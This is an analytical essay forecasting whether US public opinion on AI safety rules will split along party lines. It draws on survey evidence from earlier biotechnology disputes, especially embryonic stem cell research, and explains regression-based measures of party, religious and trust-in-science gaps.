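# Predicting party divisions over AI safety from past biotechnology disputes

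## What is being forecast and the terms it needs

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Researchers and companies did most of the early arguing about it, but legislators and voters have since joined in, and Americans are now forming opinions on how far government should go. Those opinions divide less by party than opinions on most issues. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in February and March 2026 whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation.

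Americans took political sides on other technologies before AI, but those sides only sometimes came to match the parties. When a new technology becomes a political issue, who ends up on which side, and can we predict this from the record of earlier technologies?

"AI will become partisan" is too vague a forecast to check. A checkable forecast has to name the groups, the direction of the difference between them, the survey question and a date. An example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is "By 2028, Republicans will be at least 20 points less likely than Democrats to favor government testing of AI models before release."

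### Gaps, sorting and polarization

A *cleavage* is a lasting division of opinion between social groups, such as political parties or more and less religious people, rather than a difference that appears in one poll and is gone by the next. Abortion is a good American example. *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, by the political scientist Morris Fiorina, showed that Republicans and Democrats began to separate on abortion after 1992 and kept separating through 2014, when its data end.

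The *party gap* is the percentage-point difference between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a question. In the Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, for instance, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, a gap of 25 points.

The gap between parties can grow while average opinion stays the same. Suppose a country has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and a pollster asks all of them whether AI companies should have to test their models before release.

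| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Everyone in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 62% | 58% | 60% | 4 points |
| Year 5, if the parties sort | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| Year 5, if both parties sour on the rule | 42% | 38% | 40% | 4 points |

If the parties sort, most Republicans come to oppose a rule that majorities of both parties backed in year 1, but overall support does not change. If support instead falls equally in both parties, overall support drops by a third and the party gap stays the same.

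*Partisan sorting* is the process by which people's views on an issue come to match their party. In the invented country, it could happen in two ways. Thirteen Democrats could start supporting the testing rule while thirteen Republicans stop supporting it. Or thirteen Democrats who dislike the rule could become Republicans while thirteen Republicans who like it become Democrats, which would produce the same percentages without anyone changing their mind about the rule. Most of the research that Fiorina cites finds that people change their views more often than their party, though one study found the reverse on abortion. Sorting also happens as voters die and are replaced by younger ones whose views fit their party better.

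*Polarization* is movement of opinion toward opposite extremes. Abrams and Fiorina (2015), in *Party Sorting*, describe it as the extremes growing at the expense of the middle. Fiorina distinguishes it from sorting with a second hypothetical electorate of 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (30 liberals and 70 conservatives), and 100 moderate independents. If every moderate becomes a liberal or a conservative and joins a party, and each party keeps its 70–30 mix, the electorate has polarized but the gap between the parties is the same as before. If instead the 30 conservative Democrats trade places with the 30 liberal Republicans, the parties have sorted perfectly, but the electorate has not polarized because all 100 moderates remain.

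Real opinion on abortion looks much like the sorting case. The General Social Survey, a long-running study at the University of Chicago, measures in how many of six circumstances respondents think a woman should be able to get a legal abortion. The average stayed near four for about four decades, while Democrats ended up at about 4.5 and Republicans at about 3.5. That gap is modest given that the party platforms are directly opposed. On same-sex marriage and gun rights, the average shifted as the gap opened. Both parties became more accepting of same-sex marriage, but Democrats moved further. Republicans did nearly all the moving on gun rights.

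### Signals, religion and trust

According to Fiorina, politicians and activists start the sorting, and the public follows later. A *party signal* (political scientists say "elite cue") is a public position taken by a party's leaders that supporters use as a guide to their own view. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) were interviewing the same Danes repeatedly in 2010 and 2011 when major parties, including the prime minister's, suddenly proposed cutting a widely used unemployment insurance program by half and, later, abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. Supporters of those parties moved about 15 points further toward the new position than similar people whose party had not switched. Supporters who had opposed the cuts came to back them.

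In one of the two Danish cases, the interviews before and after the party's reversal were less than two months apart. On abortion, ordinary American partisans took nearly two decades after *Roe v. Wade* to line up behind their parties. The most likely reason for the difference is that people notice an abrupt reversal by their own party on a specific policy much more easily than a slow drift in party platforms. Whatever the reason, a small party gap on AI in 2026 is weak evidence about the gap in 2030.

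Party leaders' signals also seem to matter more on some subjects than on others. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to COVID-19, reviews research in which voters rely most on their leaders when an issue is new and difficult and they depend on the news media for information. AI fits that description well. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* notes that where party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to be further apart than less-educated ones, because they are better at spotting their leaders' signals. Leaders were still sending few signals on AI in the spring of 2026. In March, Sanders and Schneier (2026) complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders were taking a strong stand.

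*Religiosity* is how religious a person is. Surveys measure it by how often people attend services, how important they say religion is to them or, sometimes, how fundamentalist their religion is. Religiosity overlaps with party in the United States, but many Democrats attend church, so a dispute can divide religious people from everyone else without dividing the parties much.

*Trust in science* is confidence in scientists, or in the scientific community as an institution, as measured by surveys. Pew asks people how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the best interests of the public, and *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reproduces this question. Someone who answers "a great deal" has high trust in science, but may still reject a particular product, such as genetically modified corn.

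### The biotechnology disputes

Americans were arguing over genetic engineering before it was much of an industry. By the mid-1970s biologists could splice together DNA from different organisms, a technique they called recombinant DNA. They worried that dangerous bacteria might pick up resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless microbes might acquire genes that cause cancer. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how scientists first paused some of the work themselves and then drew up a safety framework at a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. That framework became federal guidelines the following year. In 1977, after months of public meetings, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance stricter than the federal rules.

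The essay presents this history as a guide to governing AI, with the caveat that no past case is a perfect analogy. Using history to forecast who will take which side is a different task, and five disputes matter most for it.

Genetically modified food comes from crops or animals whose DNA has been altered directly, such as corn engineered to make its own insecticide. Opponents feared harm to health and the environment, disliked the power it gave seed companies, and often found it unnatural.

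Embryonic stem cells can grow into nearly any tissue in the body, and researchers hoped to treat diseases such as Parkinson's with them. Obtaining them has usually meant destroying a human embryo a few days old. People who believe that life begins at conception regard that as killing.

Human cloning would create an embryo with the same DNA as an existing person, using the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Almost everyone who objected to it opposed creating a cloned child, which they considered unsafe or an affront to human dignity. Many also opposed cloning embryos for research because researchers would destroy them.

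Vaccines prepare the immune system to fight a disease before a person catches it. They are much older than the other technologies here. People have objected both to their possible side effects and to governments, schools or employers requiring vaccination.

Human gene editing changes the DNA in human cells, often with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. Most of the unease is about editing embryos, because any children would pass the changes on to their descendants and because parents might pick traits unrelated to health.

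These disputes are more useful together than any one of them alone because the objections differ in kind. Disputes over embryos involve religious belief, which disputes over corn mostly do not, and disputes over compulsory vaccination involve attitudes to government.

### What counts as an AI safety policy

AI safety policies are rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all from *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Pollsters have asked Americans about these:

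- Testing before release, in which someone checks a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before the public can use it. It matters who does the checking. Gallup found 72% in favor of independent experts running the tests, 48% in favor of the government and 37% in favor of each company testing its own.
- Disclosure of test results, and a government power to block a release. In the June 2026 survey behind Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of adults supported mandatory disclosure and 80% supported the power to block.
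- Audits, in which outside inspectors examine systems already in use and can require the company to fix what they find.
- Liability, which makes a developer pay when its model causes harm.
- Limits or pauses on development, along with requirements that people stay in control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

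Policies with the same name can differ greatly. "Testing", for example, can mean a requirement that can block a model's release or a mere formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework built around mandatory government evaluation before release, on the grounds that the evaluator could not block a release and that developers could proceed anyway if the evaluator missed a deadline. A respondent who says yes to "testing" has not chosen between such a framework and one that gives the evaluator a veto.

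Polls also cover different kinds of AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, for programs that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, 79% favored a government test before use and 78% favored audits. These results are evidence about frontier AI only if respondents think of it and these programs alike, which they may not. Rules on political deepfakes, local data centers and job losses are also AI policy, but they address other harms.

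### Worry is not support for a rule

Worrying about AI and wanting a particular rule are separate opinions, and they can divide the public differently. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. With about 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the sample, that five-point gap could easily be noise. But in the same sample, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 22-point gap that is too large to be noise.

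The Pew report *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. Although Democrats are keener on regulation, only 36% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 54% of Republicans. Democrats had more faith in the European Union. Republicans presumably trusted the United States more partly because a Republican held the White House when Pew asked. If so, an election could reverse the trust figures without changing how worried anyone is about AI.

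The choice of policy tool matters as well. In a Fox News poll of May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. But when asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

Worry about AI is still associated with support for regulating it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, while left–right ideology made no significant difference.

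I would not take this result as a reason to doubt that a party divide is coming, because the survey's design does not support that conclusion. The estimate pools all seven countries, only about 2,000 of the respondents were American, and it measures ideology rather than party. The survey also took place in December 2025, before most American politicians had taken a clear position.

### Why the United States

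The forecast concerns the United States because the patterns behind it are largely American. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that liberal Americans trust scientists more than conservative Americans do. In most countries they found no credible link between politics and trust, whether they measured politics from left to right (41 countries) or from liberal to conservative (48). In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trust scientists more than people on the left do.

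The link between religiosity and trust in science also varies by country. Earlier research tied religiosity to negative attitudes toward science in the United States, but across the 68 countries religious people trusted scientists slightly more, and the link was positive in Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia. A forecast that uses religiosity or trust in science would therefore need rebuilding for almost any other country. Cologna and colleagues suspect that political leaders' attitudes explain these differences better than ordinary voters' outlook does, which fits what Slothuus and Bisgaard saw in Denmark.

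Limiting the forecast to the United States is also practical, because with two dominant parties the party gap is a single number, while Denmark or Germany would need a table of them. Foreign evidence can still show how a mechanism works, as the Danish study does for party signals. It is harder to say how strongly American voters would respond to a similar reversal, but one study that Fiorina cites found more hostility between party supporters in the United States than in Britain, and voters who dislike the other party more have an extra reason to follow their own.

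## How surveys measure a divide by party, religion or trust

The party gap is easy to calculate, but it does not by itself show why the parties differ. Republicans and Democrats also differ in religion, race, age and schooling, and any of these could cause the gap. Similarly, a gap between religious groups can come from differences in party.

Climate change is a good example of the latter. Alper (2022), in *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment*, reported on a Pew survey of 10,156 adults. Among the most religious, 42% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, against 72% of the least religious. Evangelical Protestants and people with no religion were even further apart, and for these two groups the survey also gives the figures by party:

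| Share calling climate change extremely or very serious | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestants | 78% | 17% | 34% |
| No religion | 86% | 34% | 70% |
| Gap | 8 points | 17 points | 36 points |

The overall gap is more than twice as wide as the gap inside either party because a much larger share of the evangelicals were Republicans. The percentages imply that about 28% of the evangelicals and 69% of the people with no religion were Democrats. If 69% of the evangelicals had been Democrats too, about 59% would have called climate change a serious problem (0.69 × 78 + 0.31 × 17), and the gap would have been 11 points. The other 25 points come from the difference in party mix.

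Alper also held age, gender, education, race, income and religious commitment constant, which cut the evangelical gap to 5 points. The gap between the most and least religious fell from 30 points to 10, but the party gap fell only from 58 points to 54.

The raw gaps are still real differences between groups. A campaigner who wants to know how many evangelicals worry about climate change needs the raw figure, while someone who wants to know whether religion has much to do with that worry needs the adjusted one. Forecasters need both, because they are trying to predict the raw party gap and have to know what produces it.

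### What a regression does

Adjusting by hand works for two factors but soon becomes unworkable with more. A seven-point ideology scale, three-point scales for religion and trust in science, and five levels of education make 315 combinations. A survey of 835 people would average fewer than three people in each.

Regression gets around this by assuming that each factor adds a fixed amount to a person's answer, whatever the other factors are. For support for stem cell research, the equation might be:

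support = a + b₁ × conservatism + b₂ × religious fundamentalism + b₃ × trust in science + b₄ × education + … + error

Software finds the values of a and the b's that bring the equation's predictions closest to people's answers. Each b is a *coefficient*, the expected difference between the answers of two people who are one step apart on that scale and alike on everything else in the equation.

For questions with two possible answers, analysts usually use logistic regression. The right-hand side of the equation is the same, but the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, so a 75% chance of a yes means odds of 3.

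Regression can separate two influences only if they don't always occur together. If every conservative belonged to a fundamentalist church and no liberal did, nobody could tell the effect of politics from the effect of religion. Religious liberals and secular conservatives make it possible to separate the two.

Controlling for other variables can also remove part of the effect being measured. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, gave a medical example in which smoking raises the risk of stroke partly by making HIV infection more likely. In a regression that includes both smoking and HIV, the smoking coefficient leaves out the added risk that comes from HIV. The same may well happen with religion. If a religious upbringing makes some people conservative, and their conservatism turns them against stem cell research, a model that controls for ideology leaves this indirect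 effect out of religion's coefficient. Small adjusted effects of religion are therefore weak evidence that religion did not matter.

### Six issues and one model

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, applied the same model to six issues using data from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Surveys: government funding for embryonic stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, concern about climate change, the benefits and harms of nanotechnology (building materials and devices atom by atom), and willingness to eat genetically modified food.

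Besides ideology, religion and trust in science, each model included general education, science education, a science literacy score, age, gender and race. The models for climate change and nanotechnology also included a measure of subject knowledge. Drummond and Fischhoff scored answers so that higher numbers meant agreement with the scientific evidence, a description that doesn't fit views on whether taxpayers should fund embryo research well.

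| Issue | People | Political conservatism | Religious fundamentalism | Trust in science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | −0.160 (0.02) | −0.189 (0.04) | 0.224 (0.05) |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | −0.186 (0.04) | −0.447 (0.07) | 0.357 (0.09) |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | −0.280 (0.04) | −0.733 (0.07) | 0.332 (0.09) |
| Climate change | 141 | −0.232 (0.07) | −0.165 (0.12) † | not asked |
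| Nanotechnology | 832 | 0.025 (0.06) † | −0.316 (0.10) | 0.486 (0.14) |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | −0.084 (0.06) † | −0.105 (0.10) † | 0.436 (0.14) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is. A dagger marks a coefficient that is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could too easily explain it. Drummond and Fischhoff required a p-value below 1%, stricter than the usual 5%, because they ran many tests. The stem cell and climate models are ordinary linear regressions and the other four are logistic, so coefficients from the two kinds of model are not comparable.

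The survey measures ideology on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. For trust, people say whether they have hardly any, only some or a great deal of confidence in the people running the scientific community. Religion is classed as liberal, moderate or fundamentalist. These classes probably don't come from people's own reports about their religion, although Drummond and Fischhoff describe them that way. According to SSRIC, a California State University group that produces teaching material on survey data, the survey's directors created the fundamentalism variable by classifying religions. A person who belongs to a fundamentalist denomination but rarely thinks about it would then count as fundamentalist.

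Religion and ideology were only weakly correlated in these data (0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the model could separate their effects reasonably well.

### From coefficients to people

The stem cell question, the General Social Survey's *scresrch*, offers four answers on whether the government should fund the research: definitely, probably, probably not and definitely not. Scored from 4 down to 1, these make a scale three points long. Conservatism has a coefficient of −0.160 a step, and six steps separate the two ends of the ideology scale:

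6 × −0.160 = −0.96

In the model, an extremely conservative person scores almost one answer category lower than an extremely liberal person who is the same in every other measured respect. The average answer across both waves was about 2.95, close to "probably should". If a moderate gives that answer, the extreme liberal is at 3.43, about halfway between "definitely" and "probably", and the extreme conservative is at 2.47, about halfway between "probably" and "probably not". Allowing for the standard error, the true gap is likely to be between 0.7 and 1.2.

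Few Americans place themselves at either end of the scale. An ordinary liberal and an ordinary conservative are four steps apart, and the gap between them is 0.64. That is a clear divide, but by this estimate most conservatives are not strongly opposed to the research.

The modified food model is logistic, so its coefficients need a different conversion. The General Social Survey's *eatgm* question, asked only in 2006, had three answers, which the model reduces to willing or unwilling to eat such food. Raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of the trust coefficient gives an *odds ratio*:

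e^0.436 ≈ 1.55

Each step up in trust multiplies the odds of being willing by 1.55. In 2006, 618 of the 903 people who picked an answer were willing, which is 68%, or odds of 2.17. Multiplying by 1.55 gives odds of about 3.35, or 77%. One more step of trust therefore adds about 9 percentage points to a typical person's probability of being willing, and does not make them 55% more likely to be willing. The standard error is fairly large, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.

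Coefficients for different scales are hard to compare because the scales differ in length. On evolution, the religious and ideological divides are about equally wide. Going from one end of the scale to the other multiplies the odds of accepting evolution by 0.23 for fundamentalism and 0.19 for conservatism. Yet the coefficient for fundamentalism is more than two and a half times the one for conservatism, because the fundamentalism scale has only two steps. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015) avoids this problem by reporting, for each of 22 science issues, how far the predicted probability of an answer changed between the lowest and highest value of each factor.

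### What "no relationship" means

A divide could still be sizable when its coefficient has a dagger. Over six steps, the conservatism estimate for modified food is compatible with extreme conservatives having anywhere from about a third of extreme liberals' odds of being willing to eat it to slightly higher odds.

Other evidence makes a large political divide over modified food unlikely. Discover's *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?* tabulated the same survey question and found that 30% of liberals, 30% of moderates and 31% of conservatives would not eat modified food. In a separate 2014 survey of 2,002 adults, Pew Research Center also found no difference by party or ideology in views on whether such food is safe.

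The climate result is more doubtful because it comes from only 141 people. Drummond and Fischhoff concluded that concern about climate change was associated with politics but not with religion. Alper surveyed about 10,000 people and still found a 10-point difference between the most and least religious after holding party constant. The surveys were twelve years apart and measured religion differently, so their results could differ for those reasons, but the small sample alone could explain why Drummond and Fischhoff found no association with religion.

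The paper's abstract matches its table least well on nanotechnology, where the table suggests a religious divide but no political one. The abstract reports little evidence of either. The political coefficient is almost zero, but the religious coefficient, −0.316, meets the paper's 1% threshold for significance, and the paper acknowledges the association in its discussion. From the liberal to the fundamentalist end of the religion scale, the odds of giving the favorable answer fall by almost half (e^−0.632 ≈ 0.53).

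Measuring religion as well as party matters for any forecast about a young technology. Religious Americans were warier of nanotechnology before the parties had taken sides on it, and a poll that broke the results down only by party would not have shown this.

Trust in science had the most consistent association with people's answers. More trusting people gave the more favorable answer on all five issues where the model included trust. For climate change, only a raw correlation is available, and it is weak (0.14), because the people who got both the climate question and the science literacy test were not asked about trust. The association with trust did not vary detectably with ideology, religion or education.

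### Education widens gaps that already exist

To test whether schooling brings people closer together on scientific questions, Drummond and Fischhoff added one extra term at a time to each model, such as conservatism multiplied by education. A negative coefficient on that product means the gap between conservatives and liberals grows with each level of schooling.

For stem cells, this coefficient was −0.044. Education runs from 0 for people who did not finish high school to 4 for people with a graduate degree, so the effect of each step of conservatism is 0.176 stronger in the most educated group than in the least educated. Over the six steps of the ideology scale, that makes the gap between extreme liberals and extreme conservatives 1.06 points wider in the most educated group, or about one step on the answer scale.

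Three measures of education, two kinds of identity and six issues made 36 such tests. Sixteen were significant at the 1% level, and in all sixteen the gap was wider among people with more education or science literacy. All sixteen were on stem cells, the Big Bang, evolution or climate change, the four issues that already divided people by ideology. None of the twelve tests on nanotechnology and modified food was significant at that level. The paper's title calls this polarization, but the study measured a gap between groups.

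Drummond and Fischhoff offer several explanations. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, or their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. More speculatively, they may be more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. This last explanation fits nanotechnology best, because some religious groups had taken positions on it but had not publicized them enough for most people to know them, however well educated. It also fits the research on party signals, in which college-educated partisans are further apart where leaders openly disagree.

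Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, challenged the idea that clever people use their reasoning to defend their side. They surveyed two online samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans on 17 contentious topics, including vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They measured reasoning with puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, a scale of openness to contrary evidence, and a test of how profound people find randomly generated nonsense. If the idea were right, beliefs in the two parties should shift in opposite directions as reasoning improves. This happened on no topic in the first sample and on three in the second: global warming, evolution and the Big Bang.

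Counting each topic separately for each party and sample gives 68 cases. Across both parties, better reasoners were closer to the scientific position in 40 cases and farther from it in 6, while reasoning made no detectable difference in the other 22. The second sample is weaker because nearly half of its members failed at least one attention check and stayed in the analysis.

This is a good objection to one explanation for the education result, but not to the result itself. A gap can widen while both sides move in the same direction, if one side moves further. On 12 of the 17 topics, Pennycook and colleagues found that the link between reasoning and belief depended on party, and they say reasoning seemed to matter for one party but not the other. *Understanding factual belief polarization* describes the same combination for climate change, where highly educated people are less likely to reject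 the scientific consensus, yet ideology predicts their views best.

These surveys also don't show that schooling itself widens the gap. They compare different people at one time, and people who go to graduate school may already have been more political. Following the same people through college would be a better test.

### One question per issue, in 2006 and 2010

Drummond and Fischhoff asked one question per issue, and some of the questions are poor. To favor stem cell research in this survey, a person had to think that it was worthwhile and that the government should pay for it, so conservatives who liked the research but disliked the spending would have answered no. This could be a problem for the worked example, because some of the 0.96 gap on stem cells may reflect views on public spending. Pew Research Center found that 83% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans thought government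 investment in basic science pays off in the long run.

To answer the climate question, people had to assume that climate change was happening, which many Americans disputed. The food question gave people no way to say that they would happily eat modified corn but worried about its effects on the environment.

The General Social Survey's *nanowill* question asks whether the benefits of nanotechnology will outweigh the harmful results, but people's answers to such a broad question may not match their more detailed views. Faunalytics' *Study Highlights Flaw In Common Approach Of Public Opinion Surveys About Science* summarizes an experiment at North Carolina State University in which people answered a similar question and then a series of questions about specific risks and benefits. People who had first said that the risks outweighed the benefits saw more benefits than risks when asked about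 specific ones.

The age of the data is the more serious limit for forecasting. The model pools the 2006 and 2010 answers and allows the average to differ between years, but it assumes that each step of conservatism or fundamentalism has the same effect in both, so it cannot detect whether the divide widened or narrowed in between. The model also uses ideology rather than party, and the correlation between the two was only 0.60 and 0.67 even in Pennycook and colleagues' samples from more than a decade later. The stem cell coefficients describe a dispute that was already years old by 2006, and they cannot show whether religion or party came first.

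## Embryonic stem cells and cloning: a religious divide that became a party divide

Surveys from 2001 to 2004 show that Americans divided over stem cells first by religion, then by party about three years later, during a presidential campaign.

### An argument about embryos

The dispute began with the moral status of the embryo. In August 2001, according to Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*, 36% of Americans thought embryos deserved the same protection as other human lives, while 60% chose an answer stressing that an embryo cannot develop on its own. Although all embryonic stem cell research destroyed embryos, support for funding it also depended on how and why the embryos were created. Earlier that month, 55% wanted the government to fund research on embryos that would otherwise be discarded, 46% on embryos created for research and 28% on embryos cloned from human cells.

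Religion was the main dividing line. Pew Research Center's *Public Makes Distinctions on Genetic Research* reports a 2002 survey of 2,002 adults. Highly committed white evangelicals opposed federal funding for stem cell research by 58% to 19%. Black Americans overall favored it, but highly religious black Americans opposed it by 48% to 39%. Liberals and conservatives were 31 points apart, but the party gap was only 10 points, with 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in favor. On a related question that year, moderate and liberal Republicans were slightly more supportive of the research than moderate and conservative Democrats.

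The parties had long fought over abortion, which also raises the question of when human life begins, so opponents of stem cell research had good reason to connect the two. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar who reviewed more than 150 polls, pointed to commissioned polls suggesting that opponents would do best by tying the research to abortion and making it a moral and religious issue (Ohio State University, *As Stem Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed and Undecided*). The New Atlantis (2008) described an alliance of research supporters citing polling that showed seven in ten Americans in favor of lifting the funding restrictions, while the Catholic bishops cited polling that showed six in ten against any funding.

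Because embryo research was linked to abortion, people with firm views on abortion could work out where they probably stood on the research. But the link did not guarantee opponents a majority. Gallup reasoned in 2005 that, since two-thirds of Americans accepted legal abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, most should also accept research on discarded embryos.

### President Bush's limit

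On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on existing cell lines (colonies of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). According to Gallup's summary, the government would not fund work on cells from newly destroyed embryos, embryos created for research or cloned embryos. Within days, 60% of Americans approved of the policy.

A president had now taken a visible position, but the public did not divide by party in response. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, a 2014 paper by Nisbet and Ezra Markowitz, attributes this to a split among Republican leaders, some of whom supported funding while others sided with religious groups. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that religious identity and belief mattered most, and that party made no significant difference to support for funding in 2001,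 2002 or 2003 after controlling for other influences.

### The 2004 campaign

Democratic strategists saw stem cells as a wedge issue that could pull moderate Republicans away from Bush. Their candidate, John Kerry, promised to lift the limit. The actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralyzed, campaigned for the research, and Pope John Paul II spoke against it. Researchers interviewed 425 registered voters in September and again in October, after a presidential debate. The share who knew that Kerry favored funding rose from 43% to 68%.

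Pew Research Center (2005) asked whether it was more important to conduct research that might lead to cures or to avoid destroying the potential life of embryos. These are the shares who chose research:

| | March 2002 | December 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 68% | +23 |
| Republicans | 38% | 45% | +7 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 26% | 33% | +7 |
| White Catholics | 43% | 63% | +20 |
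| Secular | 66% | 70% | +4 |
| Attend services weekly or more | 28% | 38% | +10 |
| Seldom or never attend | 58% | 72% | +14 |

The party gap grew from 7 points to 23, while the gap between people who attend services weekly and people who seldom or never do grew only from 30 to 34. Republicans became somewhat more favorable to the research, but support rose three times as much among Democrats, and by 30 points among liberal Democrats.

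In other polls, too, most of the change was among Democrats. Gallup (2005) found that the party gap had changed much in recent years on only one of its moral issues, stem cell research, because support surged among Democrats. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky, whom Nisbet and Markowitz quote, concluded that voters had taken their cues from party leaders. That is plausible, but Pew interviewed different people each time, so some of the change could come from people switching party. Support was also rising in nearly every group, presumably because the prospect of cures was getting more attention.

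The size of the party gap depended on how pollsters worded the question. *Stem Cells Divide Republicans and Democrats* (McMurray, 2004) reported that in an October 2004 Gallup poll, 76% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans wanted the government to ease or remove its restrictions. This 39-point gap was much wider than the 23-point gap Pew found two months later. Gallup asked about the government's current restrictions in the middle of a campaign over them, while Pew asked people to weigh cures against embryos.

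California's voters approved Proposition 71 in the same November election, committing $3 billion of state money to stem cell research over ten years. Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion* reported that 53% of Americans later said they supported it. Majorities had therefore backed both Bush's tight limit and California's expansive program. Gallup attributed this to inattention, since only 12% of Americans were following the debate very closely in May 2005.

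### Vetoes, a reversal and a gap that stayed

Congress twice passed bills to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and Bush vetoed them in July 2006 and June 2007. Barack Obama removed the funding limit by executive order in March 2009, shortly after a poll in which 52% of Americans wanted the restrictions eased or dropped. Campaigning and news coverage then declined.

The party gap did not. Gallup asks every year whether various practices are morally acceptable, and the table compares stem cell research with human cloning. The figures come from Gallup's veto report, Gallup's *America* (2006), Gallup's *America* (2012) and, for 2026, the Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets*.

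| Morally acceptable | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research, 2006 | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
| Stem cell research, 2012 | 72% | 44% | 28 points |
| Stem cell research, 2026 | 75% | 48% | 27 points |
| Cloning humans, 2006 | 8% | 8% | 0 points |
| Cloning humans, 2012 | 13% | 10% | 3 points |
| Cloning humans, 2026 | 7% | 4% | 3 points |

Each survey covers only about 1,000 adults, roughly 300 from each party, so chance could explain much of the widening between 2006 and 2012. But a 27-point gap seventeen years after the main policy dispute ended is too large to be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans still disagree about stem cells, even though few people now hear about them from politicians.

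Federal policy has also kept changing. In January 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paused approval of new embryonic stem cell lines, though scientists may still use the 503 already approved (NIH 2026). NIH cited falling demand and the growing use of adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. In its *Public Comment* (2026), the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the review. Policy on fetal tissue research has swung more sharply. The first Trump administration restricted the research, the Biden administration reversed those restrictions in 2021, and the second Trump administration imposed a new cutoff (Scientific American).

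### Party and beliefs about science

Nisbet and Markowitz wanted to know whether party mattered more than people's general beliefs about science. They pooled eight telephone surveys that Virginia Commonwealth University ran between 2002 and 2010, with about 8,000 adults in all. Respondents said how strongly they favored or opposed medical research using stem cells from human embryos.

Two pairs of statements measured beliefs about science. People had "scientific reservations" if they agreed that research pays too little attention to society's moral values and creates as many problems as solutions. They had "scientific optimism" if they agreed that research is essential for improving lives and that medical technology helps people live longer and better. High and low scores on the two measures give four groups:

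| Group | Share of adults | Favor the research | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific optimists (high optimism, low reservations) | 36% | 74% | 30% | 38% |
| Conflicted (high on both) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 36% |
| Disengaged (low on both) | 16% | 59% | 24% | 38% |
| Scientific pessimists (low optimism, high reservations) | 23% | 39% | 30% | 32% |

Optimists were 35 points more likely than pessimists to favor the research, yet 30% of each group were Republicans.

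The regressions support the same conclusion. Nisbet and Markowitz used ordered probit, a relative of logistic regression for answers ordered from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor". Their first model included religion, views on abortion, ideology and demographic traits. They then added party, followed by the two beliefs. Adding party improved the model's fit by 44 on a chi-square measure, while adding the beliefs improved it by 470. In the final model, Republicans' support was 0.29 units lower than Democrats'. Going from the lowest to the highest score on the reservations scale lowered support by 0.93 units, and the same change on the optimism scale raised it by 0.85.

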